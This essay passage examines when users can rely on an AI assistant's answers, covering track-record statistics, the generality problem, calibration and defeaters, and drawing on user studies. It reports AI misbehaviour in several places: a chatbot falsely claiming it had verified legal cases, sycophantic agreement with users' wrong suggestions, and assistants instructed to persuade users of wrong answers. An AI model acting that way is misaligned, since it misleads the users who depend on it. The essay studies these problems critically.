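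### From checked answers to the next one

Written out in full, Ruth's argument is:

1. Every answer she checked on questions of a certain kind was right.
2. Those answers are a fair sample of the assistant's answers to questions of that kind.
3. The assistant has not changed since she checked them.
4. Her new question is of the same kind.
5. So the new answer is probably right.

The first step also assumes that her checks were sound. If she compared the assistant's dates with a website that contains the same mistakes, the dates would match even where they were wrong.

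The answers a user checks can easily misrepresent an assistant's overall accuracy, because people rarely choose at random what to check. If a user looks up only the answers that surprise her, she will find a higher error rate than the assistant's usual one. If she looks up only what she can confirm in a minute, she will probably find a lower rate, because facts that are easy to look up tend to appear in many documents, and models seldom get those wrong. She could avoid both biases by rolling a die before she reads each answer and checking the answer whenever she rolls a six. Hardly anybody does this, so most users' records are less informative than their length suggests.

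### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the assistant gets a proportion *e* of such questions wrong. If its errors are independent, the probability that *n* randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. An assistant that is wrong one time in ten will still get ten out of ten right about 35% of the time, so Ruth's ten successes would not be very surprising even from a fairly poor source.

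To find out what a clean record rules out, one can ask which error rates would have made it unlikely. Statisticians often take 5% as the cut-off. Setting (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If an AI assistant has given *n* answers without an error, and *n* is large, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, an error-free record of that length would turn up less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

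| Right answers in a row | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits are deliberately pessimistic, and a best estimate of the error rate is much lower. Someone who initially considers every error rate equally likely can use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability that the next answer is right at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* right answers and no wrong ones. That is 92% after ten right answers and 98% after 59. So Ruth has a decent reason to expect the eleventh date to be correct, although she can't exclude the possibility that the assistant gets one date in five wrong. The estimate is good enough for her son's homework, but for her medicines she would care more about the pessimistic limit, and even a 1% error rate might be too high if a mistake could put her in hospital.

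A single error in 59 checks raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. Ruth would then need 93 checks in total, with no second error, to bring it back under 5%.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the assistant is working from last year's tax rules, it may get a series of related questions wrong. Ruth may learn little more from ten checks that all depend on one rule than from a single check.

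### Sixty checks over six subjects

Users seldom check answers about only one subject. Suppose Ruth has checked 60 of an assistant's answers, ten each about history, cooking, grammar, travel, tax and medicines, and found no mistakes. She can be 95% confident that the average error rate across the six subjects is below 5%. But she has made only ten checks in each subject, so at the same confidence level, the error rate in any one of them could be nearly 26%.

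Both figures can be true because the errors may all be in one subject. If the assistant never made a mistake in five of the subjects but was wrong about medicines 25% of the time, its average error rate would be only about 4%. She would still have about a 6% chance of seeing no mistakes in her ten checks on medicines, and her fifty checks on the other subjects could not have exposed the problem.

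Ruth would need 59 clean checks in each subject, 354 in total, to get every limit under 5%. The limits are slightly higher if she wants to be 95% confident that all six hold at once, because a lucky run in any one subject could mislead her. Ten clean checks in each subject then support a limit of only about 38%.

The same system answered all 60 questions, so its success with history is some evidence that it will be right when Ruth asks about medicines. How strong that evidence is depends on how much the assistant's accuracy varies between subjects, and ten checks per subject, even with no errors found, are too few to show that. Fricker's complaint about measuring the reliability of "testimony in general" also applies here.

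### The generality problem

Ruth's division of the questions into six subjects was arbitrary. She could have divided them into 60 or not at all, and her evidence about the next answer would have looked different each time. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that it is fatal to process reliabilism.

In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is plainly justified. Reliabilists say this is because a reliable process produced it, but the particular events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and only types of process have success rates. Smith's process belongs to countless types, including forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and judging the species of a tree behind a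 solid obstruction. Sight is fairly reliable, and judging by leaf shape is more so. Smith's window counts as a solid obstruction, but most solid obstructions are opaque, so people who judge trees through them usually get the species wrong. Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory doesn't settle whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman demand a general rule for choosing the type. Picking whichever type gives the right verdict in each case wouldn't explain the verdicts, because the type would be chosen to fit them. The rule must also give believable verdicts, and it must not bring in another standard of justification under a new name, for instance by sorting beliefs by whether they have adequate evidence.

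Everyday categories are too broad. A hasty glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the garden but not to count its leaves. Very narrow categories fail too. Jones looks at an elm leaf, counts the notches along its edge and divides by six. He gets nine, which he has arbitrarily decided is the magic number for elms, so he concludes that the leaf is from an elm. If only elms have a leaf edge exactly like that one, his process, described in full detail, always gives the right answer, even though he is only guessing. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

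Ruth has the same problem with her tax deadline. The assistant's answer belongs to many classes: everything it tells her, its answers about tax, its answers about local deadlines, its answers without a web search, and its answers to questions she typed in the evening. The error rate may be low across everything it tells her but high for local deadlines. The narrowest class contains only this one answer, so its error rate is either zero or 100%, and she can't tell which unless she already knows the deadline.

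Local reductionists face this problem too, because anyone who cites a source's record must say which past answers belong to it. But the reliabilist needs a fact about which class settles whether a belief is justified, while Ruth needs only a class whose record is good evidence about her question. Several classes may qualify, and she can use the most informative one.

### Drawing a domain

A class of questions is more useful as a domain if it meets four conditions:

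1. The user can tell from the question alone, before she knows whether the answer is right, that it belongs to the class.
2. The answers depend on the same things going right.
3. No obvious way of splitting the class would separate questions with very different error rates.
4. The class contains enough checked answers to support a worthwhile limit.

The first condition stops people from redefining what a track record covers after they find an error. If the assistant misdates a Balkan treaty, Ruth can't then decide that her clean record was only ever about treaties in western Europe.

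The second condition concerns the causes of error. An assistant's chance of error depends on how many documents state the fact, whether the fact changes, whether it depends on details about the user, whether the assistant has to calculate or only recall, and whether it searches the web.

School subjects are poor domains by this standard, since history includes both famous treaties and obscure ones. "Dates of events that any encyclopedia covers" is a better domain, and Ruth can usually tell whether a question belongs to it. It includes scientific discoveries and composers' births as well as treaties, so she may accumulate checked answers faster than she would with treaties alone.

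Local tax deadlines are a well-defined domain, but they provide far too few questions. If Ruth has four deadlines a year, 59 checks will take her almost 15 years. She could widen the class to official dates and fees that the assistant looks up online, such as the cost of a parking permit or the closing date for school applications. All of these depend on the assistant finding the right page and reading the current date or fee from it. The wider class is reasonable, but it assumes that tax pages are no harder to find or read than the others, and her few checks on tax can't confirm that.

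Even a carefully drawn domain can contain unexpected failures. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, most models failed one spatial question although they handled three similar ones well, and no user could have put that question in a separate class beforehand. Such failures count toward the domain's error rate, and a random sample will reveal them only if it is large enough to include some.

Conee and Feldman would probably object that the fourth condition picks a class partly for the quality of its evidence, which they forbid reliabilists to do. That would be a fair criticism of a theory of justification. An internalist can accept the conditions as they stand, because he thinks justification depends on Ruth's evidence. An externalist can use them as practical advice, but he still has to explain which class's actual error rate determines whether her belief is justified.

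### Does reliability run out where the user's knowledge does?

Ruth doesn't have to look up every answer she checks, because she already knows some of them. She can use a method Magnus calls calibration, in which the user asks about the part of a topic she knows and, if the source gets that part right, trusts it about the rest. This works with most human experts because it would be a coincidence if their reliability ended exactly where the user's own knowledge did. If a plumber correctly explains the parts of a boiler that Ruth understands, he very probably understands the other parts too, since he learned about them together. Magnus argues that a chatbot has no expertise in this sense, and that its success on one topic is little indication of how it will do on the next.

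His example is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a philosophical claim whose name appears in only a handful of papers. When he asked ChatGPT about it directly, it replied that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a closely related and widely discussed argument, it answered quite well, but then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. One reply credited the idea to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the thesis's name shows that the second and third people should be Rudner and Douglas. A user who knew about inductive risk would have used the good answer to judge the system's reliability, and so had reason to believe the bad ones. Her test question would even have helped cause the error, because it led the system to discuss a thesis that it otherwise said it had no information about.

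Magnus was using ChatGPT 3.5, and the example worked until the end of 2023. Models have improved so much since then that it doesn't show how often calibration misleads people now. The reasoning behind the example is less dated, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) states a similar argument precisely.

Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking why short exams work for people. People misunderstand the haiku, a Japanese form of poem, in only a few regular ways, though endless misunderstandings are possible in principle. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every example wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the mistakes people actually make, and Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Anyone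 who can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people do must have grasped it if they answer the whole keystone correctly. But a system that can misunderstand it in ways no human does might answer the keystone correctly and still be wrong about other examples.

In a test covering 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models from 2024 and early 2025 gave correct definitions 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme was but then failed to write lines that rhymed.

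The failure rates are out of date, but the argument about exams does not depend on them. If a model scores 95% on a random sample of an exam's questions, we can expect it to score about 95% on the others. To conclude anything about different tasks, we also have to assume that the model's misunderstandings resemble people's.

Magnus may have understated the problem in one respect. Amateurs mostly know what books and websites repeat often, and language models learn that same material best. So when Ruth calibrates on what she knows, she is probably testing the assistant on the easiest part of the topic. On the other hand, current assistants have absorbed far more about most topics than any amateur. The assistant's accuracy on events she remembers is therefore fair evidence of its accuracy on a treaty she simply never read about, but poor evidence if hardly anybody has written about the treaty.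 She would learn more by asking about obscure things she happens to know, such as the history of her grandmother's village.

### What people conclude from a few answers

Very few users define domains or count their checks. They form an impression from the answers they see. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how such impressions form, using 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate.

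For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other, so people don't generalise from every answer they see. But when they did generalise, they were sometimes mistaken. People who saw Llama 2 solve a problem about income and spending became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, which it got wrong. Others saw it keep track of players changing positions in a football match, but it then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording.

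The researchers trained a small language model called BERT to predict these changes of belief, and used its predictions to compare eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's predicted expectations best. When errors were weighted so heavily that a user would rely on a model only if she was 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes matter most, because people become overconfident about them. But GPT-4 was only slightly behind, scoring 0.379 on a scale from zero to one, while the other seven scored between 0.381 and 0.392. This part of the study also relied on BERT's predictions of people's expectations instead of measuring them directly.

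In a hypothetical case from the same paper, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who discovers the first model's limits will ask it only about arithmetic and never get a wrong answer. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus will naturally trust it with single-variable calculus too, and get wrong answers. An assistant can therefore improve on every test and still cause more false beliefs, if its remaining gaps are where users don't expect them.

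*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that people judge AI by what is difficult for humans. They read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that people find easy and its successes on tasks that people find hard.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a less clear effect on actual use. In the study, 577 Americans saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were in the simplest diagrams for some participants and in the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors in simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen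 errors in complex diagrams bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The average bid also fell by only six cents when the number of errors in ten rose from one to five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants saw, the value of a chance at 50 cents would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool, and some may have disliked the gamble. Still, the pattern suggests that people learn too slowly from a track record even when they can see it.

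In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted it to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks, and revealed the correct answer after every trial. Participants adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rules of probability required. They also carried their estimates from one task into the next. When a participant's final estimate on one task was ten points higher, their first estimate on the next was about three points higher.

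Biswas and colleagues count any such carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict for a real assistant, because the same model does all the tasks, and a model that is poor at one thing is often poor at others. But people may carry over too much. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related even after they had seen evidence that they weren't. Ruth could guard against this by keeping a written tally for each domain, which would show her that she had made three checks on medicines, instead of leaving her with a general feeling that the assistant is good.

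### When the assistant changes

Schneider's worry about updates applies to a user's own record of a chatbot's accuracy as well as to published tests. Magnus points out that engineers may even adjust a chatbot between conversations without announcing a new version. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether a number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, roughly the rate expected from random guessing.

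New versions are usually better overall, so Ruth need not discard her whole record after an update. But a new version can still be worse on a particular kind of question, so the cautious course is to count only her checks of the current version. If her 60 clean checks are spread evenly over four versions, only 15 apply to the latest one, which supports an error-rate limit of 18% instead of 5%. If versions change that often, an ordinary user may never collect enough checks on one version to reach 5%.

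Updates also make it hard to interpret a corrected mistake. Magnus notes that when a chatbot stops giving an awful answer that people publicly mocked, the developer may have improved the system in general or fixed only that one case. If Ruth finds an error, she can check whether the new version is better by asking new questions of the same kind. Repeating the old question may show only that its answer was fixed.

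### Errors that never come to light

Many users would say that their assistant has never been wrong, by which they usually mean that they have never caught a mistake. Some mistakes will never be caught. If the assistant misdates a treaty and the user's teacher doesn't notice, the user has no sign that the date was wrong. A user given the wrong tax deadline will probably find out from a letter and a fine. A bad answer about medicines may cause tiredness that the user blames on the weather.

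Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that participants followed accurate assistants more often than inaccurate ones only when they were told the correct answers. Participants answered 30 tricky two-choice questions about physics, probability and similar topics, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistants 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistants 38% of the time and the inaccurate ones 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive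 in this condition.

An ordinary assistant isn't trying to mislead anybody. Participants also knew too little to resist a bad argument easily, since people in an earlier trial had answered the same questions correctly only 47% of the time. But users often consult an assistant when they know little about the subject. The experiment suggests that five conversations without feedback are not a track record, though they may feel like one.

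The earlier formula can take account of this. Suppose Ruth notices a proportion *d* of the assistant's errors. The chance that any one answer produces an error that she notices is then *e* × *d*, and *n* answers without a noticed error support only the limit

*e* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *d*.

If a user notices only half of an assistant's errors, 59 apparently clean answers put its error rate below 10%, rather than below 5% as they would if she noticed every error. If she notices one in ten, they put it below 50%. If she notices none, even a thousand apparently clean answers put no limit on it. A user's general satisfaction with an assistant is therefore weak evidence that its medical answers are right, because she would notice few of the mistakes. It is stronger evidence about recipes, because she eats the results and would notice more of them.

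### Letting the assistant vouch for itself

Ruth might try to uncover hidden errors by asking the assistant whether its earlier answers were right. In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel used an example to explain what is wrong with building a record this way. Roxanne believes her car's fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. Each time she looks at it, she notes that it reads "full", for instance, comes to believe that the tank is full, and concludes from the two that the gauge was right that time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never measured the fuel in any other way.

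This is called bootstrapping. If the gauge works, every step seems acceptable under process reliabilism. Yet Roxanne has clearly learned nothing about her gauge, and Vogel took this as an objection to the theory.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. Non-reductionism about testimony is one such theory. If Ruth may believe the assistant by default, she may believe that the treaty dates from 1847. She also knows that the assistant gave 1847, so she can count the answer as correct. After 60 answers, she could credit the assistant with a perfect record without having checked any of them. One could block this by requiring her to know first that the source is reliable, but then she would face the regress that troubles global reductionism.

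A more attractive reply is to keep the default right to believe and reject only the final inference. Roxanne's method would have given the gauge a perfect score no matter how badly it worked, so the score is no evidence that it works. In the formula, *d* is zero. A non-reductionist can therefore allow Ruth to believe 60 answers without allowing her to count them as successful tests.

Asking an assistant to reconsider an answer is slightly better than Roxanne's method, because the assistant may give a different answer, which would reveal a problem. If it repeats the answer, though, Ruth learns mainly that it is consistent, and models get some questions wrong every time. It may also describe a check it never made. Magnus recalls a lawyer who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the cases it had given him were real. It replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access.

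### Other people's records

A published benchmark avoids bootstrapping, because a model that answers badly will get a bad score. But the benchmark is itself testimony, since Ruth has to take the testers' word for the results. Strict reductionists would require her to have reasons for believing the testers that don't rest on more testimony, and most users have no such reasons. Lackey's dualism requires less. Ruth could satisfy it by knowing that the testers publish their methods and don't sell the model, as long as the results are in fact reliable.

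A benchmark with 3,000 questions measures an assistant's error rate to within about two percentage points, so luck hardly affects the result. But the questions are not Ruth's, and the testers may have used a different version of the assistant or different settings. Her own checks cover the questions she asks and the assistant she uses, but there are too few of them to measure the error rate as precisely.

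A user can take a starting estimate of the error rate from the benchmark for the nearest domain, then check some answers herself to see whether it holds for her questions. Suppose the published rate is 5% and three of the first ten answers she checks are wrong. If her questions were like those in the test, she would see three or more errors only about 1% of the time, so she should stop relying on the published rate. If all ten answers were correct, that would be consistent with the published rate, but also with a rate three times as high.

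Ruth has to depend almost entirely on other people's records of the assistant's accuracy when she asks about her medicines, because she can't judge the answers herself and asks too few such questions to learn much from her own experience. A team of pharmacists could put 299 randomly chosen questions about drug interactions to the current version of her assistant, and if it got them all right, they could report an error rate below 1%. That would be far better evidence than any number of correct dates, provided that Ruth gives the assistant the same details about doses and health as the pharmacists would.

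## What should make a user doubt a particular answer?

Even an assistant with an error rate below 1% is sometimes wrong, and Ruth can't tell from the rate which answers to doubt. She needs signs that are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. People use many such signs to judge speakers and websites, but some don't work for AI assistants.

### The usual signs of a good source

Magnus describes how people judge claims they find online. They test the source on what they already know, and they consider its authority, whether it writes like an expert, whether its claims are plausible, and whether other sources agree. He argues that chatbots undermine all of these methods. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, which answered from memory, whereas assistants in 2026 often cite web pages and sometimes decline to answer.

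Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it only models how people talk and write. He imagines a language model trained on everything people have written about chess. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. He accepts that researchers found an internal representation of the board in a model trained only on records of Othello games. But a general chatbot has also learned from essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*, and he expects such material to interfere.

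This argument seems hasty. An encyclopedia has no model of the world either, and people treat it as an authority because of the editors and rules behind it. An assistant could likewise earn some authority on a subject by doing well on good tests of that subject. When the assistant only relays the tax office's notice, Ruth can appeal to the office's authority.

Magnus's argument about style is stronger. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn a subject together with its way of talking. Newer assistants write well about nearly everything, whether or not they are right, so their style can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

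He extends the point to confidence, arguing that a chatbot's tone varies independently of its claims. Newer assistants differ here. Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, usually declines questions it can't answer correctly. When an assistant like that does answer, this is some evidence that it is right, whereas an assistant that answers everything provides no such evidence.

On Magnus's view, Ruth can reject an absurd answer but shouldn't accept an answer merely because it sounds reasonable, since a chatbot doesn't separate its guesses from its assertions. He also thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that a user who also consults traditional sources may not need a chatbot at all. This last objection is weaker when an assistant cites pages, because it can save Ruth much of the searching. But three pages that copied a date from the same place are no better evidence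 than one, and two assistants may make the same mistakes.

### Reasons to think the answer is false

A rebutting defeater usually comes from something the user already knows or from another source. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues give an example in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. In March 2023, one of them asked Google and ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa. Google answered 1503 and ChatGPT answered 1802. Anyone who knows roughly when Leonardo lived can reject 1802. Someone who doesn't know can still see that the answers conflict, and should believe neither until she has a reason to prefer one.

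A user's existing belief may be strong enough to keep even when an assistant's answer conflicts with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Alvin Plantinga in which a letter disappears from an office. The narrator had a motive to steal it, and a reliable colleague claims to have seen him nearby, but he clearly remembers spending the day in the woods. Plantinga thinks he may go on believing his memory. Ruth would likewise be right to dismiss an assistant's claim that her shop didn't exist last year. Her memory of last year's tax deadline is a weaker reason to reject a different date for this year, because the deadline may have moved.

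The case is less clear when the user has no good reason for her own belief. Suppose the assistant says the treaty dates from 1847, but Ruth is convinced, for no good reason, that it dates from 1850. Plantinga holds that even an irrational belief can defeat a rational one, so Ruth couldn't reasonably accept the assistant's answer while she remained convinced. William Alston replied that a belief can defeat another only if it has better grounds.

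The problem also arises in practice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, one participant proposed a mistaken theory to a chatbot that was less inclined to agree. The chatbot pointed to a different cause. The participant kept the theory and later rated the chatbot low on reliability because it had disagreed. On Alston's view, this participant had no good reason to doubt the chatbot. Plantinga could agree that the theory was poor, but would say that the participant had to give it up before accepting the correction.

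### Reasons to distrust the basis of the answer

Undercutting defeaters are harder to notice, because the answer itself may look fine. One arises when a question falls outside the subjects on which the assistant has a track record. If Ruth trusts it about a rare drug because it did well on common ones, she loses her reason for trusting it when she learns that nobody tested it on rare drugs. Reductionists could also count this as what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a no-reason defeater, the realisation that one has no grounds for a belief that needs some. For a non-reductionist, the lack of tests would not be enough unless Ruth also had some reason to think that assistants do worse on rare drugs.

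An answer that changes when the user rewords the question gives her a more definite reason for doubt, provided the new wording still asks the same thing. The date when a tax is due, for example, may differ from the last date for paying it without a penalty. If the question is the same and the assistant says 1847 the first time and 1848 the second, at most one of the two answers is right. If it says 1847 three times and 1848 once, at most three of the four are right. A steady answer may also be wrong, since Kelly and colleagues found that models get some questions wrong nearly every time.

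A cited page that doesn't support the answer removes a reason the user thought she had for believing it. In a similar case in the encyclopedia, Mark's wife tells him that Peter, a computer expert, says Mark's computer has a hardware fault. Mark then learns that it was John who said so, and that John knows little about computers. Ruth is in Mark's position if she follows a link that supposedly leads to the tax office and finds a forum post. If the link does lead to the tax office but the page gives a different date, the page also gives her reason to think the answer is wrong. If the page doesn't mention the deadline, she has no more reason to trust the answer than if the assistant had cited nothing, and she should probably trust it less, because she has just seen the assistant misreport a source.

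Leading questions are a problem because assistants tend to agree with users. Suppose Ruth thinks that 1847 and 1848 are equally likely and asks, "It was 1847, wasn't it?" If the assistant agrees with 98% of correct suggestions and only 2% of incorrect ones, a "yes" should make her 98% confident. If it also agrees with 40% of incorrect suggestions, a "yes" should make her only 71% confident (0.98/1.38). If it agreed with everything, she would learn nothing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found users complaining that ChatGPT's approval had become meaningless because it would approve of any position. Such complaints about trust appeared in only about 1.3% of the discussions, while about 10% expressed positive feelings about the agreement or similar behaviour.

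Hume treated a witness's stake in a claim as a reason to doubt it, and a developer's commercial interest is a similar reason to doubt an assistant's answer. If the developer earned a commission whenever users bought a certain accounting program, Ruth would have a reason to discount the assistant's praise of it, though the program might still be the best one. The commission would give her no new reason to doubt the date the assistant gave for the treaty.

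A company's interest in an answer can also be indirect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people's trust in a model's competence was higher for an agreeable model than for a less agreeable one, by 8% in a study with live conversations and 6% in a study with hypothetical ones. A company that wants people to come back therefore has some motive to let its assistant agree with them, which gives users a reason to be careful about praise and reassurance even if nobody is paying for a particular answer.

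### Doubts a user ought to have

A doubt that Ruth ought to have about an answer (a normative defeater) can make her unjustified in believing it, even if she feels no doubt. The least controversial cases involve evidence that the person already has. Madison's *On Social Defeat* gives the example of someone who can't bring himself to accept overwhelming evidence against his belief. Ruth would be in this position if she had seen the assistant get three tax deadlines wrong and had dismissed the mistakes as bad luck.

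Sanford Goldberg goes further and thinks that what a person should have known can count against her belief even if she was in no position to know it. His clearest examples involve jobs. A daycare worker should know where the children are, even if one has got lost on an outing and the worker has no way to find out where that child is. Goldberg bases this on what other people are entitled to expect. Madison sees no need for a special social kind of defeater and offers the broader rule that anything a person ought to believe on epistemic grounds can be a normative defeater for her.

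On Goldberg's approach, whether public error rates are normative defeaters depends on what others can expect the user to know. A client can expect a lawyer to know that assistants have invented court cases, so this fact counts against her belief that a case an assistant has just supplied is real, even if she has never heard of the problem. Nobody expects a shopkeeper to know how her assistant scored on a test of specialist knowledge. But it seems fair to expect any adult who regularly uses an assistant to know that it sometimes makes things up.

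An alternative standard is how easily the user could have found the evidence, but this looks too strict for justification. The web has put so much evidence within reach that few beliefs would be justified if every doubt one could look up counted against them. In an example from Gilbert Harman, your friend Donald is in Italy, but as a joke he has sent you letters saying that he is in San Francisco, and they are in your pile of unopened post. Some philosophers think these letters prevent you from knowing that he is in Italy, because you could so easily have read them. By that standard, a test result that Ruth could find in a minute might count against her belief.

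Even if a user ought to know the error rate, she may not have to give up her belief. If she had already allowed for a rate of 5% and the actual rate is 2%, the actual rate is no reason for her to be less confident.

### The warning that AI can make mistakes

Many assistants display a general warning that AI can make mistakes. Because the warning applies equally to every answer, it is unclear how it should affect Ruth's belief about the treaty. If it is enough to make that belief unjustified, it seems to do the same to her belief in everything else the assistant says. But if it makes none of her beliefs unjustified, it seems to serve no purpose.

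The puzzle is easier to solve because a reason for doubt can partly defeat a belief's justification. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man hears drops against the window and believes it is raining. His wife tells him the neighbour is spraying the house with a hose, but she has the look she gets when she is trying to fool him. He can't quite believe her, but he should be less sure that it is raining.

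How far the warning should lower Ruth's confidence in the answer depends on the error rate she had already assumed for this kind of question. If she has no other evidence about the answer, her confidence should be 100% minus the error rate she ought to assume after reading the warning. A user who thought the assistant was never wrong, and now accepts that it is wrong 5% of the time, should drop from 100% to 95%. Her confidence should not change if she had already assumed 5%.

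The same drop can also matter for one answer and not for another. Suppose 90% confidence is enough for the homework, but Ruth wants 99.9% before she takes two medicines together. If the error rate is 5% for both, she may still rely on the date but not on the answer about the medicines. The warning weakened both beliefs by the same amount, and only one of them fell below the level she needed. (Some philosophers think the stakes affect only what it is reasonable to do, and not what it is reasonable to believe. They can make the same point about acting on the answers.)

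So the warning can defeat some beliefs without defeating all of them. It is also not a problem that the warning changes nothing for a user who had already allowed for enough mistakes, just as a wet floor sign changes nothing for a customer who watched someone mop.

The general warning appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it is no evidence that a particular answer is wrong. A selective warning would be more useful. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and adds "I'm not sure" to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Its answers with that remark will be wrong 24% of the time, and those without it about 2% of the time.

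Part of the puzzle remains, because the usual warning doesn't include an error rate. Strictly, it rules out only a rate of zero. Ruth has to estimate *e*₁ from published tests or her own checks, and it will differ between treaties and medicines. She also can't tell whether the company shows the warning because mistakes are common or because its lawyers recommended it.

### What can restore a belief

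A reason to doubt an answer doesn't go away just because the user gets used to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kurtis, who sees his wife in a romantic embrace with a neighbour but rationalises what he saw and goes on believing that she is honest with him. His belief remains unjustified until he has a good reason to discount what he saw.

An answer to a reason for doubt may show that the reason is false, or only that it doesn't count for much. In a well-known example, a man sees someone he recognises as Tom Grabit steal a library book. He then hears that Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away and that his identical twin was in the library. He is justified again in believing that Tom stole the book if he learns that she never said this, or that she did say it but is a compulsive liar. In the second case, he should still believe that she said it, but stop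 treating it as evidence about the theft.

If Ruth finds a page that dates the treaty to 1848, she may have missed that the page is about a different treaty. Or the page may give the year the treaty took effect, while the assistant gave the year the two countries signed it.

How Ruth should check an answer depends on why she doubts it. If she suspects that she led the assistant to its answer, she can start a new conversation and ask without suggesting a date. That won't help if the cited page doesn't support the answer, in which case she needs a page that does. If two wordings of her question produced different deadlines, she needs to find out why. Perhaps she mentioned in only one of them that her shop is a limited company. If she's worried that commissions influenced the answer, she needs a source that doesn't earn any.

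A longer explanation from the assistant is usually not enough to settle a user's doubt, because it comes from the source she has begun to doubt. It can be enough if she can judge the steps for herself, as with a sum.

Confidence in a belief may also recover only partly. Suppose Ruth was 95% confident of 1847 until an equally good source gave 1848, which left her 50% confident of each year. A third source, which is right 90% of the time and errs independently, now gives 1847. Her confidence in 1847 should rise to at least 90%, but not necessarily to 95%.

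### Do users notice wrong answers?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones by their wording. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which ordinary users don't see.

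They then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was between 75% and 78% for the models' internal confidence, but only 59% or 60% for participants who read the models' normal explanations. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers.

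In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanations. Participants gave lower ratings to answers that expressed doubt. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, participants judged the answers noticeably more accurately. But when participants also chose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to find a better one.

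The models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models found difficult, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who weren't allowed to look anything up had little except the wording to judge by. The study is therefore a good test of whether an explanation's wording reveals that an answer is wrong, though it is a poor guide to how often users believe wrong answers.

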